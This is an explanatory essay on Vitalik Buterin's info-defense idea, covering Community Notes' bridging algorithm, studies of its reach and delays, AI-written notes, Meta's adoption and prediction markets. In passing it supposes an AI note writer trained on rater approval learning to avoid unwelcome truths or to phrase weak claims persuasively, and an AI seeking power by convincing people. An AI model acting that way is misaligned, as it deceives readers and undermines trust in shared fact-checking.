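# Info-defense in Vitalik Buterin's d/acc: resisting misinformation without a central judge of truth

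## What info-defense is and why Buterin wants no central judge of truth

Info-defense is Vitalik Buterin's name for technology that protects people from deception when reasonable people may disagree about who the deceiver is. Misinformation is the standard example, but Buterin also includes scams, fraud and deepfakes. Buterin cofounded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain, so no single company has to run it). He introduced the term in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that Fortune (2023) reported was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

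Andreessen had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He calls his programme d/acc, a play on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The d stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin wants builders to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, without handing more power to central authorities. In a follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he set the programme against "a singular elite that decides what is true, false, good or evil" for everyone else. Avoiding such an elite is hardest in info-defense, because the obvious way to protect people from falsehoods is to appoint someone to identify those falsehoods.

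### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology by dividing the world into atoms and bits. He splits atoms by size, into large physical things and biology, and bits by how hard it is to agree, in principle, on who the attacker is. He uses the term cyber-defense when agreement is easy and info-defense when it is hard. His main examples of info-defense are Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

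| Domain | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, broken supply chains | Resilient infrastructure, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filtering, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber-defense | Digital attacks with an undisputed attacker | Encryption, secure chips in phones |
| Info-defense | Deception with a disputed attacker | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

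A denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic until ordinary visitors cannot get in. Stopping one counts as cyber-defense even if nobody ever learns who sent the traffic, because everyone can agree in principle that the sender is malicious and differs morally from a person trying to read the page.

A crypto scam is Buterin's intermediate case. The victim approves the payment and the software works as designed, but the victim has been deceived about what the transaction will do. Obvious scams cause little argument, and MetaMask, a popular wallet (a program for holding and spending cryptocurrency), blocks websites on a list of known scams. People disagree about less obvious cases. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin remarked that Bitcoin "maximalists" will proudly call Ethereum a scam and him a scammer.

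When a political claim is disputed, each camp sees the other as the source of the deception. Buterin added in the interview that people have often confidently called something misinformation and then turned out to be wrong.

He also said the distinction might be "unique to myself", and it has a weakness. His definition doesn't separate who the attacker is from whether the attacker is in the wrong. This makes no difference for everyday hacking, but some people would cheer a denial-of-service attack on the website of a government they are at war with, while agreeing on who the attacker is.

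A computer can check a digital signature with mathematics alone, but no calculation can settle whether an investment is a Ponzi scheme or a politician's statistic is misleading. Buterin therefore calls info-defense "inherently more collective" than cyber-defense, because the user has to draw on the judgement of a large and sophisticated group of people. Something must then combine those judgements into an answer. Governments and platforms have usually given this job to a central arbiter whose verdict reaches everyone. Buterin objects that this presupposes an authority that already knows what is true, and he asks what info-defense would look like without that assumption.

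### The argument against a central arbiter

Buterin never lays out his reasons as a formal argument, but four premises recur in his essays and in the interview:

- Societies where defence is easy sustain freer government.
- Good tools for filtering information reduce the need to fight over censorship.
- The centre can itself be the source of error.
- Fact-checking from above has lost public trust.

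Buterin links free government to easy defence. He credits mountains partly for Switzerland's devolved democracy and for the stateless societies of Zomia, the highland region of Southeast Asia described by the anthropologist James C. Scott. His contrasting example is the open Eurasian steppe. Where defence is hard, he argues, people go through a war of all against all and end up ruled by the strongest.

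A few examples cannot establish a law of politics, and Buterin gives Swiss political strategy part of the credit. The lesson from mountains is also hard to apply to information. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, objected that most technologies serve both attack and defence, and that people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping their listeners. Buterin had anticipated part of this objection by comparing "defense" to "freedom", a principle that stays useful although people argue about its exact limits. The comparison works for vaccines and missiles but less well for info-defense, which by definition deals with cases where people disagree about who is attacking.

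The computer scientist Wei Dai, whose response Buterin discussed with 80,000 Hours, raised a broader doubt about whether defence can keep up. Dai expects AI to speed up research in every direction, so a single field that favours attackers could be enough for catastrophe. Buterin answered that strong defences in one field can compensate for weak ones in another, as they have before. He conceded that the transition could be dangerous even if the end state is not.

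**Filters instead of censorship**
Buterin starts with a failed proposal he made while advising Gitcoin Grants, which divides a pool of money among projects according to how many people support each one. When some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share. Many participants hated the idea. Buterin concluded that decentralised groups find it much harder to respond to bad things than to reward good ones, and mob justice is the notorious example. He thinks this is why even democratic organisations often let a central board decide how to respond to bad things.

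If defensive tools let readers block an account or see a correction next to a false post, nobody has to rule on whether the post may exist. But these tools help only people who heed them. Someone who refuses a vaccine because of a false post can still infect a neighbour who read the correction. People can also try to manipulate the tools. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that war gives people huge incentives to manipulate Community Notes, and he mentioned concerns that Russia was using large numbers of accounts to get notes taken down. The tools still lower the stakes of the dispute without ending it, because a quarrel over a note is milder than a quarrel over deletion.

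In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin's example of a central authority getting the truth wrong is the World Health Organization (WHO). He blames "centralized epistemology" for its failure, for years, to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (Lewis, 2022), a feature in *Nature*, confirms the delay, reporting that the WHO first said the virus did not spread through the air and then took two years to correct itself. Nogrady (2024) reports that the WHO amended its official document on transmission only in December 2021. Early advice therefore focused more on surface cleaning, handwashing and distancing than on masks and ventilation. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the organization should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. A fact-checker who took the WHO as the standard of truth early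 in the pandemic would have marked the claim that Covid is airborne as false.

Centralisation may not have caused the mistake. Trish Greenhalgh, a health researcher at Oxford, told Lewis that the WHO's advisers on infection control followed their medical training and the dominant thinking in their field. An error shared by a whole profession could easily have entered a decentralised system too. But centralisation did extend the error's reach, and it probably accounted for some of the slowness in retracting it. Lewis also quotes a critic named Sandman, who distinguished reluctance to change one's mind from reluctance to tell people about the change, and said that bodies like the WHO fear losing credibility if they admit a mistake.

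According to a summary by her university, CU Anschutz (2022), epidemiologist May Chu defended the WHO by explaining that it tends to be conservative to avoid putting out information that later proves wrong. Buterin values a similar caution. In *Thoughts on Twitter's new feature Community Notes* (2023), he would rather leave ten false posts unmarked than have one post receive an undeserved note. By that standard, the WHO's worst mistake was its early denial, which did it much more harm than saying the question was open would have done.

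In the same essay, Buterin argues that years of fact-checking by people confident that they knew the truth, and knew which side lied more, led to widespread distrust of fact-checking itself. He gives no figures, and some evidence from Community Notes points the other way. Poynter (2025) reported a study by Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking site, which ranked professional fact-checkers among the three most cited sources in the notes. Users trusted notes more when they cited an accredited organisation, and those notes appeared faster. Maldita has an obvious interest in the result, but the finding suggests that many of the people who rate notes still have some trust in professional fact-checkers.

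Practitioners mostly want both professional and community fact-checking. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* interviewed 29 fact checkers, who saw community-based checking as a support for professional work, not a replacement for it. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, recalled that the company once combined its own labels with community notes, and called its later reliance on notes alone a failure (Poynter, 2023). *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) analysed a year of Community Notes data and concluded that the features that make the system credible also limit it on high-stakes and polarising content. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has long said that it does not want to be an "arbiter of truth", yet it paid for fact-checking programmes whose work Community Notes on X often relies on. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the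 mark* warned that the notes would suffer if nobody replaced that funding.

This is a strong case for having expert institutions supply evidence, but a weaker one for giving them the final verdict, which Buterin opposes. His essay on Community Notes explicitly leaves room for organisations that employ full-time specialists.

How dangerous a central judge of truth looks also depends on who one imagines running it. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, attributed his own trust in authority to growing up in well-governed Australia. Buterin replied that he is "from Mother Russia" and suggested imagining that a random major government, not necessarily one's own, takes control of everything. He was talking about powerful AI, but the exercise works equally well for a judge of truth, and it is probably his best argument for readers who trust their own officials.

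### Credible neutrality

Several years earlier, in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, Buterin (2020) had described what he would use instead of an arbiter. He wants mechanisms, meaning rules that turn many people's inputs into a decision, designed so that anyone can see they do not discriminate for or against particular people. He considers the rule "Hide any post that five people flag" credibly neutral, but not "Hide any post that our moderators consider prejudiced against blue-eyed people". He dislikes the prejudice too, but the second rule has a particular outcome written into it and leaves the judgement to the moderators.

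Buterin gives four design rules: write no specific people or outcomes into the mechanism, make the code open and its execution publicly checkable, keep it simple, and change it rarely. A favour is easy to hide in a mechanism with fifty interacting parameters, and frequent changes give the designers new chances to help their friends. The mechanism must be neutral and people must be able to see that it is, because they won't rely on a shared system if they expect others to abandon it as rigged.

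A neutral rule can still be a bad one. The five-flag rule would let any five people silence anybody. Buterin acknowledges the general problem and also requires a mechanism to be effective at solving the problem it exists for. He grants that neutrality is never total, and where no neutral mechanism exists yet, he accepts an imperfectly neutral one in the short term, including some centralised methods. His opposition to central arbiters is therefore a strong preference that he sets aside when the alternatives do not work.

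### Where the word "defense" stops fitting

Buterin admits in *My techno-optimism* that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" some of these tools into the category of defence. Defence protects well-meaning people from badly intentioned ones, or from nature, but some information tools help well-meaning people agree with each other, with no attacker involved.

Buterin's example is pol.is, a discussion tool older than Community Notes. It uses a clustering algorithm to group participants by their opinions and finds statements popular across the groups. Buterin wanted a similar tool for Ethereum, whose community had used a poll called Carbonvote to gauge opinion on contentious changes in 2016 and 2017. Carbonvote weighted votes by how much of the currency each voter held, so a few wealthy holders dominated the result. Buterin wrote that better tools for such decisions would deserve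 the name "democracy acceleration" but are "not defense acceleration per se".

In his 2025 essay, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin addresses the mismatch by adding an axis from "survive" to "thrive" to his chart of d/acc. The essay says that very similar ideas lie behind Community Notes, built for a highly adversarial setting, and pol.is, built for a reasonably cooperative one. Prediction markets are useful in both settings. The new axis gives pol.is a place on the chart even though it doesn't repel attackers. It also makes the programme broader and harder to define, since nearly any tool that helps people think together now fits. The defensive end keeps a clearer purpose, to which Buterin adds protection against an AI that tries to gain power by convincing people.

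### How much of the idea is new

The core of d/acc comes from differential technology development, an idea from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. According to this idea, the order of inventions matters, so if technology A makes technology B safe, A should come first. Buterin points to a 2022 exposition of the idea by Oxford researchers and tells effective altruists that d/acc is a "re-branding" of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

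That emphasis changes the advice. Someone concerned only with the order of inventions could welcome a powerful central fact-checking agency, provided it arrived before machine-made falsehoods became widespread, but Buterin could accept one only as a stopgap. The tools all predate his 2023 essay, so his contribution to info-defense is distinguishing it from cyber-defense and requiring that it work without an arbiter.

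Funding is also a problem for Buterin's approach. Nielsen noted that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply, and that Buterin had not said how to make safety profitable. In 2025 Buterin conceded that minimising central points of control makes many ordinary business models harder to use, and he proposed new ways for communities to fund such work together.

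## Community Notes: scoring by agreement across political camps

Twitter began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. In his 2023 essay on the system, Buterin called it the closest thing to "crypto values" in the mainstream world. An algorithm selects which notes everyone sees, and anyone can download the code and data to check the outcome.

### From draft to display

New contributors start by rating other people's notes. They can write their own once their rating score reaches 5, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. This screens out careless raters, but it also gives newcomers a reason to guess what others will approve.

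A new note has the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it, who rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can become "Currently Rated Helpful" and appear under the post for everyone. X says its own teams cannot edit notes.

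Originally, a note needed approval from only a simple majority of raters. In March 2022 Twitter switched to a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, studied how contributors rated notes before and after the switch and concluded that it made moderation less polarized.

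The algorithm tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general level of ratings across all users and notes.
- i_u is the user's generosity compared with other raters.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness score, the approval that remains once the other terms have explained what they can.
- f_u and f_n are what Buterin calls polarity, the positions of the user and the note on the main line of disagreement. Their product is positive when user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

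The program adjusts all these numbers together until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. The line of disagreement comes out of this fit, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. A note appears when i_n reaches about 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater is equally generous (i_u = 0), and the raters form two camps with polarities of +1 and −1. Note A's average rating is 0.75 in both camps. The average doesn't differ between camps, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

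All 80 raters in the first camp give Note B a 1, and all 20 in the second give it a 0. The fit must satisfy 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0, which gives i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5. Note B has the higher plain average but stays hidden. Note C has equal numbers of raters in each camp.

| Note | Average in camp +1 | Average in camp −1 | Plain average | f_n | i_n | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
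| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 | Appears |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Stays hidden |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Appears |

In this simplified version, the helpfulness score is the midpoint between the two camps' averages, minus μ. Another thousand supporters from the first camp would raise Note B's plain average to almost 1 but leave its score at 0.2.

### Whether the formula penalizes polarizing notes

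Buterin doubted that the algorithm penalizes polarizing notes. His doubt is reasonable, because Note C divides the camps but gets the same score as Note A. The simplified formula stops a large camp from outvoting a small one, but it doesn't lower a note's score for dividing the camps.

The example leaves out penalty terms that discourage large values in the fit. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on polarity (0.15 against 0.03), so the program attributes ratings to polarity wherever possible. In Buterin's simulation, good notes scored 0.30 on average, and notes with equally high ratings but more polarized support scored 0.22. Both averages are below 0.40, so the simulation shows that polarized support lowers a note's score but can't be used to predict which real notes would be hidden.

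X has since added rules on top of the formula. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the American think tank R Street, describes a filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along ideological lines, even when most of those ratings are positive. X also holds every note for at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings. The wait can last up to three hours if a second model predicts that the note would soon lose its helpful status.

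The algorithm still places everyone on a single line of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which tests a version with two lines, reports that X uses only one to avoid overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern) and expects to add more as its data grow. A single line may suit American politics, but in a country divided by language, religion and caste, a note could win agreement across one division and still be unfair to the minority side of another.

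### Checking the algorithm, and gaming it

When a note disappeared from a Chinese official's post, people suspected interference. Because the code is open, Buterin could download the data and run the algorithm himself, and he found that the ratings explained the removal. Outsiders can rarely check a moderation decision this way, and being able to do so is what he means by a mechanism that people can see is neutral.

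He also named three weaknesses. The first was complexity. Few people can follow the full code, and his own design rules for neutral mechanisms call for simplicity. The filters added since then have made the code more complex, although some protect against the second weakness, brigading, in which an organised group floods a note with ratings.

Columbia Journalism Review documented a clear attempt to vote down a note. The note earned helpful status about three hours after its author proposed it. The person whose post carried the note then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and within about a day it had lost that status. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers brought the note down, but the rules make it possible, because X keeps recalculating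 a note's status as ratings arrive. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's code on data through December 2025 and found that a very active minority of raters affects the system's stability, so a campaign may need only a few such raters.

Buterin still worried that one company controlled the only working version. Open code lets outsiders detect tampering, but X can still change the rules or shut the system down.

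### What a note does to a post

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of a note's effect. The study followed 40,074 posts from spring 2023 with a proposed note, 6,753 of which ended up displaying one. For each of those 6,753, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the mix so that its views, likes, replies and reposts matched the real post's until the note appeared. Any later gap between the post and its control estimates the note's effect.

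| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The two columns differ because most reposting happens before a note appears. Once attached, a note nearly halves further reposting. Notes that arrived soon after the post had the largest effects. Notes also shortened the chains in which one person reposts from another, the pattern typical of rumours.

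The comparison posts differ importantly from the others because raters did not agree on their notes. Matching posts on earlier engagement reduces this problem but does not remove it. As a check, the researchers treated each note as if it had appeared an hour early and found no effect in that hour, as expected if the method is sound.

### How many notes appear, and how late

*Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), by the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its content decisions, cites research on notes on X. One study found that only 8.3% of notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours, while 87.7% still needed more ratings. Another found an average delay of 65.7 hours, measured from the original post.

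More recent data show shorter waits. Among notes from September 2025 to March 2026 that received a verdict, R Street found a median wait of about six hours. Part of the improvement comes from comparing a median with an earlier average, which a few very slow notes raise much more. The share of human-written notes that appeared was 8.9%, hardly better than before.

Counting posts instead of notes gives an even lower figure. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts whose accuracy users had queried and found that between 1.9% (sports) and 5.1% (technology) displayed a note.

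Notes get stuck for two reasons. Some have too few raters. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of notes awaiting a verdict have fewer than ten ratings. Others have plenty of ratings, but not from both sides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes, 135 million ratings and data on political positions in 13 countries. Their paper's title states their conclusion: *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*.

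### Does agreement across camps track truth?

The evidence for notes that appear is fairly good. Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, judged 97% of the notes they examined on Covid vaccines entirely accurate. In every topic *Fact-check?* covered, inaccurate posts displayed notes more often than accurate ones.

Agreement is good evidence only when the two camps have separate reasons for it. If both rely on the same mistaken source, as they might have relied on the WHO early in the pandemic, the algorithm will favor notes that repeat the mistake. The algorithm may also detect the wrong division among contributors. An expert told the Oversight Board that if contributors in some country divided mainly over a football star, the algorithm would score notes by agreement across that division instead of the political one.

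Disagreement among raters is much weaker evidence about a note's accuracy than agreement is. A note can stay hidden because it is wrong, because one camp dislikes a correct statement, or because nobody rated it.

In a 2025 paper listed in *Truth with a Twist* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that contributors flag Republicans more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation. This could reflect biased contributors or a real difference in what the two groups post. The Oversight Board observes that contributors tend to write notes on their opponents' posts, but a note also needs approval from the other camp to be displayed, so bias is a less likely explanation for the notes that appear. Bias in which posts go without notes is harder to rule out, and *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging does not address omissions.

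### Missing notes against wrong ones

The most common objection to Community Notes is that it does too little, especially when it matters most. Demos, a British think tank, concluded that notes failed to curb the falsehoods behind the UK riots of summer 2024, and VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that most users never saw the notes. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. It began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website updating its totals. The agency, the governor and law enforcement disputed the allegations, and fact-checkers quickly covered them. People and AI programs proposed notes, but none appeared.

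Buterin replies that he would rather have ten deserved notes missing than one undeserved note published. People stop trusting a system that corrects people unfairly, and then they have little reason to read its corrections.

Buterin said he would tolerate ten missing notes for every faulty one, but a rough estimate from two studies puts the ratio at more than 70. One study cited by the Oversight Board found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. Of 100 such posts, 26 would therefore display an accurate note. If 97% of displayed notes are accurate, as in the vaccine study, there would be about one faulty note alongside those 26. The two studies used different samples, and a slightly inaccurate note may still deserve to be shown, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the system is more cautious than Buterin's argument requires.

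X would do better to address the shortage of raters than to lower the threshold, because nobody knows how many errors a lower threshold would let through. A note with four ratings is held back because too few people have rated it, and getting it six more ratings would not reduce accuracy.

Buterin's reply is therefore a good defence of requiring agreement, but not of the backlog or the delay. It is weakest on elections and riots, where accurate notes fail to win agreement across camps because the subject is divisive, and where a day's delay can make a correction useless. Readers need another source on these subjects, such as professional fact-checkers.

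### Meta's version

Buterin's complaint that only one version existed is now out of date. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's open algorithm. The older fact-checking labels could limit a post's reach, but Meta's *Community Notes* page says that notes do not.

Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, examined the figures that Meta published in September 2026. Meta's program had 1.4 million contributors but only about 50,000 notes, or one for every 28 contributors. More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July, but that figure doesn't measure how many false posts went unmarked. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the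 false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

Before the 2026 midterm elections, Mantzarlis collected 6,519 published notes for *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had put off limits to its fact-checkers, but many others offered opinions or unneeded context. Raters had found these notes helpful, but a helpful rating does not mean that a note corrects a false claim.

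Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's, but by November it was still publishing only a rolling list of the previous day's notes. Meta has copied X's algorithm without the transparency that made it credible, because outsiders need the ratings to repeat Buterin's check of a removed note.

The Board took no position on whether Meta should expand the system abroad, but advised it to leave out countries in conflict and countries with a history of organised disinformation. It also advised leaving out countries with repressive governments until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities. In June 2026 Meta said it would implement the recommendation "in part". Three months later it began tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, where contributors who correct the government take a serious risk. Meta has not yet published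 notes in these countries and says it will wait until the system works well.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI programs that propose notes. The number of notes appearing each day has grown by 86% since then. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported that AI wrote about 23% of displayed notes. Miller and colleagues report that by June, X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of displayed notes. DiResta found that X runs all six AI accounts that dominate the system.

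Raters generally like AI-written notes. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared, about twice the rate for human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that 13.07% of their own AI writer's notes appeared, compared with 18.02% of human notes. But their program submitted its notes late, so it collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalizes. Raters judged only 1.12% of its notes unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of human notes.

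X's claim that people decide is still true in one important sense, because a note reaches the public only if human raters approve it. X's interface lets AI programs propose and delete notes but not rate them. AI proposals also add coverage without entirely replacing human ones. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal.

But software now strongly influences which notes raters see. The Community Writer discards most of its drafts before anyone rates them, and it can delete a note after three ratings if a model predicts that the note will fail. This saves volunteers' scarce time. It also means that X, whose control of the algorithm worried Buterin, now writes most of the corrections too. X holds the program to the same limits as other AI writers and has published its code, so outsiders can at least inspect it.

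X trains the program on what raters approved in the past, which creates a less visible problem. Agreement between opposing camps is good evidence partly because it is hard to get, and a program trained to get it may learn to avoid true statements that one camp dislikes, or to phrase weak ones attractively. Regular accuracy checks by outsiders would show whether this is happening. AI raters would do more damage than AI writers, because approval would no longer show that people who disagree with each other found the note convincing.

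## Prediction markets: prices as a check on claims

Community Notes corrects claims people have already made, while prediction markets mostly concern claims about the future and weight opinions by the money bet on them. The two largest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, handled more than $44 billion of trades in 2025.

On Polymarket, users buy and sell shares in an outcome, usually Yes or No, at prices between $0 and $1. Each share pays $1 if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered.

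Suppose a Yes share costs $0.60. A trader who thinks the event has a 75% chance expects an average payout of 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, a gain of $0.15 a share. Her buying uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price, and she has no reason to continue once it reaches $0.75. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain by selling at any price above $0.50. The price settles where the two sides balance, so readers can treat it as a rough probability.

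A rich trader can move the price further than a poor one. The only check on this is that a trader who pushes the price to a wrong level loses money to whoever bets the other way.

### What a reader gets without betting

Buterin calls Polymarket a betting site for people who bet and a news site for everyone else. His first example, in *My techno-optimism*, is the week in November 2023 when the board of the AI company OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. News of threats and negotiations arrived hourly. Most readers couldn't judge how much each report mattered, but they could see how far it moved the price of a contract on Altman.

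He gave two more examples in *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024). Before the 2024 US election, Polymarket put Donald Trump's chance of winning at about 60% when other sources had the race even. Buterin was not very impressed, and rightly, since one result is only weak evidence that a 60% forecast was better than a 50% one. He was more impressed by election night, when the price of a Trump win passed 95% while many commentators were still offering Kamala Harris's supporters hope.

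The other example is Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024. Buterin had dismissed the protests as routine until he saw that people had bet more than $100,000 on a market that put the chance of President Nicolás Maduro's fall at 23%. Maduro stayed in power, but Buterin had learned from the price that the protests were a serious challenge.

Prices can also calm a reader down. In December 2025, Buterin described reading frightening headlines and then finding that traders put the chance of anything unusual at only 4%, according to DL News' *Prediction markets no riskier than stock markets*. When Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that civil war in Britain was inevitable, Polymarket's price was 3%.

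Buterin recommends reading market prices alongside the news but never trusting the prices completely. If everyone trusted them completely, he argues, any wealthy person could manipulate public opinion by moving the prices.

Buterin also has a financial stake in Polymarket. CoinDesk (2024) named him among the investors in a $45 million funding round for the company, and The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to* (2026) confirms that he took part. He was enthusiastic about prediction markets before he invested, and was using an earlier one, Augur, in 2015, but his stake is still a reason to read his defence of Polymarket with caution.

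### Starting from the question

In his 2024 essay, Buterin proposed an approach he called info finance: "start from a fact that you want to know", and then design a market that gets participants to reveal it. Most markets exist instead because people want to bet on something.

One such design tests a policy claim, such as a mayor's claim that plan A will get more people vaccinated than plan B. One market prices the chance that the city chooses A. A second pays according to the number vaccinated if the city chooses A, and nothing otherwise. If the first price implies a 50% chance and the second implies 30,000 people, traders expect 30,000 ÷ 0.5 = 60,000 vaccinations under A. A third market gives the figure for B. The comparison can still mislead, because the city might choose A only in circumstances that would favour any plan.

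Few people would trade in a prediction market on an obscure question, because no expert will spend days working out a good estimate to win a few hundred dollars. Famous questions attract careless bettors, whose losses pay the experts. Buterin thinks AI traders could make markets on obscure questions work too. An AI can study a question for very little money, so he expects even markets with $10 of volume to produce fairly good information, with a small subsidy if necessary.

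He combines this with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson for extending a panel's judgement to more posts than it can review. A panel that everyone trusts may be too slow and expensive to rule on every disputed post, so traders bet on how it would rule on each one. The panel then judges only a tiny share of the posts, perhaps one in 10,000, and traders are paid according to those rulings. Because traders don't know which posts the panel will judge, they have a reason to predict its verdict on all of them.

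Traders would have little to gain, though, if the other 9,999 markets simply refund everyone, which is one of the options Buterin mentions. A trader who expected to gain $0.15 a share would now expect $0.000015. An AI that costs one cent to run would need to buy about 667 shares, for $400, to cover its costs, and a $10 market can't absorb that. The panel would have to rule much more often, or someone would have to pay a subsidy. Buterin's other option is to settle the remaining markets by whether the average price was nearer to yes or no, but that would pay traders for guessing what other traders think.

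The scheme also still has a judge. Buterin accepts this, and says that markets supply the power while a trusted mechanism outside the market steers.

### If the AI forecasters are good, why keep the market?

A reader could ask a good AI forecaster for a probability, but would first have to decide which forecaster to use. If a platform or government chooses one for everybody, that forecaster becomes a central arbiter, and whoever runs it can tilt its answers. A prediction market lets anyone enter a model, and the models that forecast badly lose money.

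A public scoreboard could provide many of the same checks as a prediction market. It would record each model's forecasts, score them once the results were known, and give more weight to models with better records. It would not require bets, so nobody would profit from causing the event. But a dishonest model operator could build a good record on a thousand easy questions and then lie on the one that mattered. In a market, that lie costs money in proportion to how far it moves the price. A market also rewards people for contributing facts that no model has seen, such as a local official's knowledge that a vote has been postponed.

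A scoreboard of forecasters seems better than a market for millions of small questions that depend on public information. It costs less, and a $10 market is easy to distort unless other traders have money ready to correct it. The case for a market is stronger on large questions where people have private knowledge or reasons to lie. Neither method helps much if most of the forecasters run on the same few models, because they will share the same mistakes and their agreement will look like confirmation.

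### How far to trust the prices

A market is well calibrated if events priced at 5% happen about one time in 20, so a single surprise is weak evidence that a market is poorly calibrated. For example, Robert Prevost's chance of becoming pope stood at 5% before the cardinals elected him in 2025, according to DL News' *How Vitalik Buterin made $70,000 on Polymarket*.

Buterin's own betting suggests that prediction markets overprice some unlikely events. In 2025 he made $70,000 on about $440,000 by looking for markets in "crazy mode" and betting that nothing crazy would happen, such as betting that Trump would not win the Nobel Peace Prize. If those prices had been accurate, the strategy would have earned nothing on average. One bettor's good year is weak evidence, especially since people who lose money this way rarely publicize it.

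Prices can also overstate small probabilities when a market pays no interest, and Buterin has complained that most large prediction markets pay none. A trader who is certain that Britain will avoid civil war can buy No at $0.97 and collect $1 when the contract ends, a return of about 3%. If the contract lasts a year and a savings account pays 4%, she earns more by saving, so the implied probability stays at 3% even if everyone thinks the true chance is close to zero. The price was still good evidence against Musk's claim that war was inevitable, but it was a poor guide to whether the risk was 3% or 0.1%.

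Prediction markets could be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in politics, since political questions make up a fairly small share of the markets in ACDC's count. It also matters who paid for the research. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Polymarket set up an institute, which it funds entirely and runs as a branch of the company, to study how well prediction markets forecast.

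Trading volume is a doubtful guide to how seriously traders take a question, because one person can inflate it without adding any information by trading with himself through two accounts, a practice called wash trading. In the Venezuelan case, Buterin noticed the amount of money traded as well as the price, and the possibility of wash trading makes that amount a weaker signal. Advertising can also mislead the public. Masnick (2026), discussing a Wall Street Journal investigation, criticised Polymarket for promoting itself through influencers who staged winning bets.

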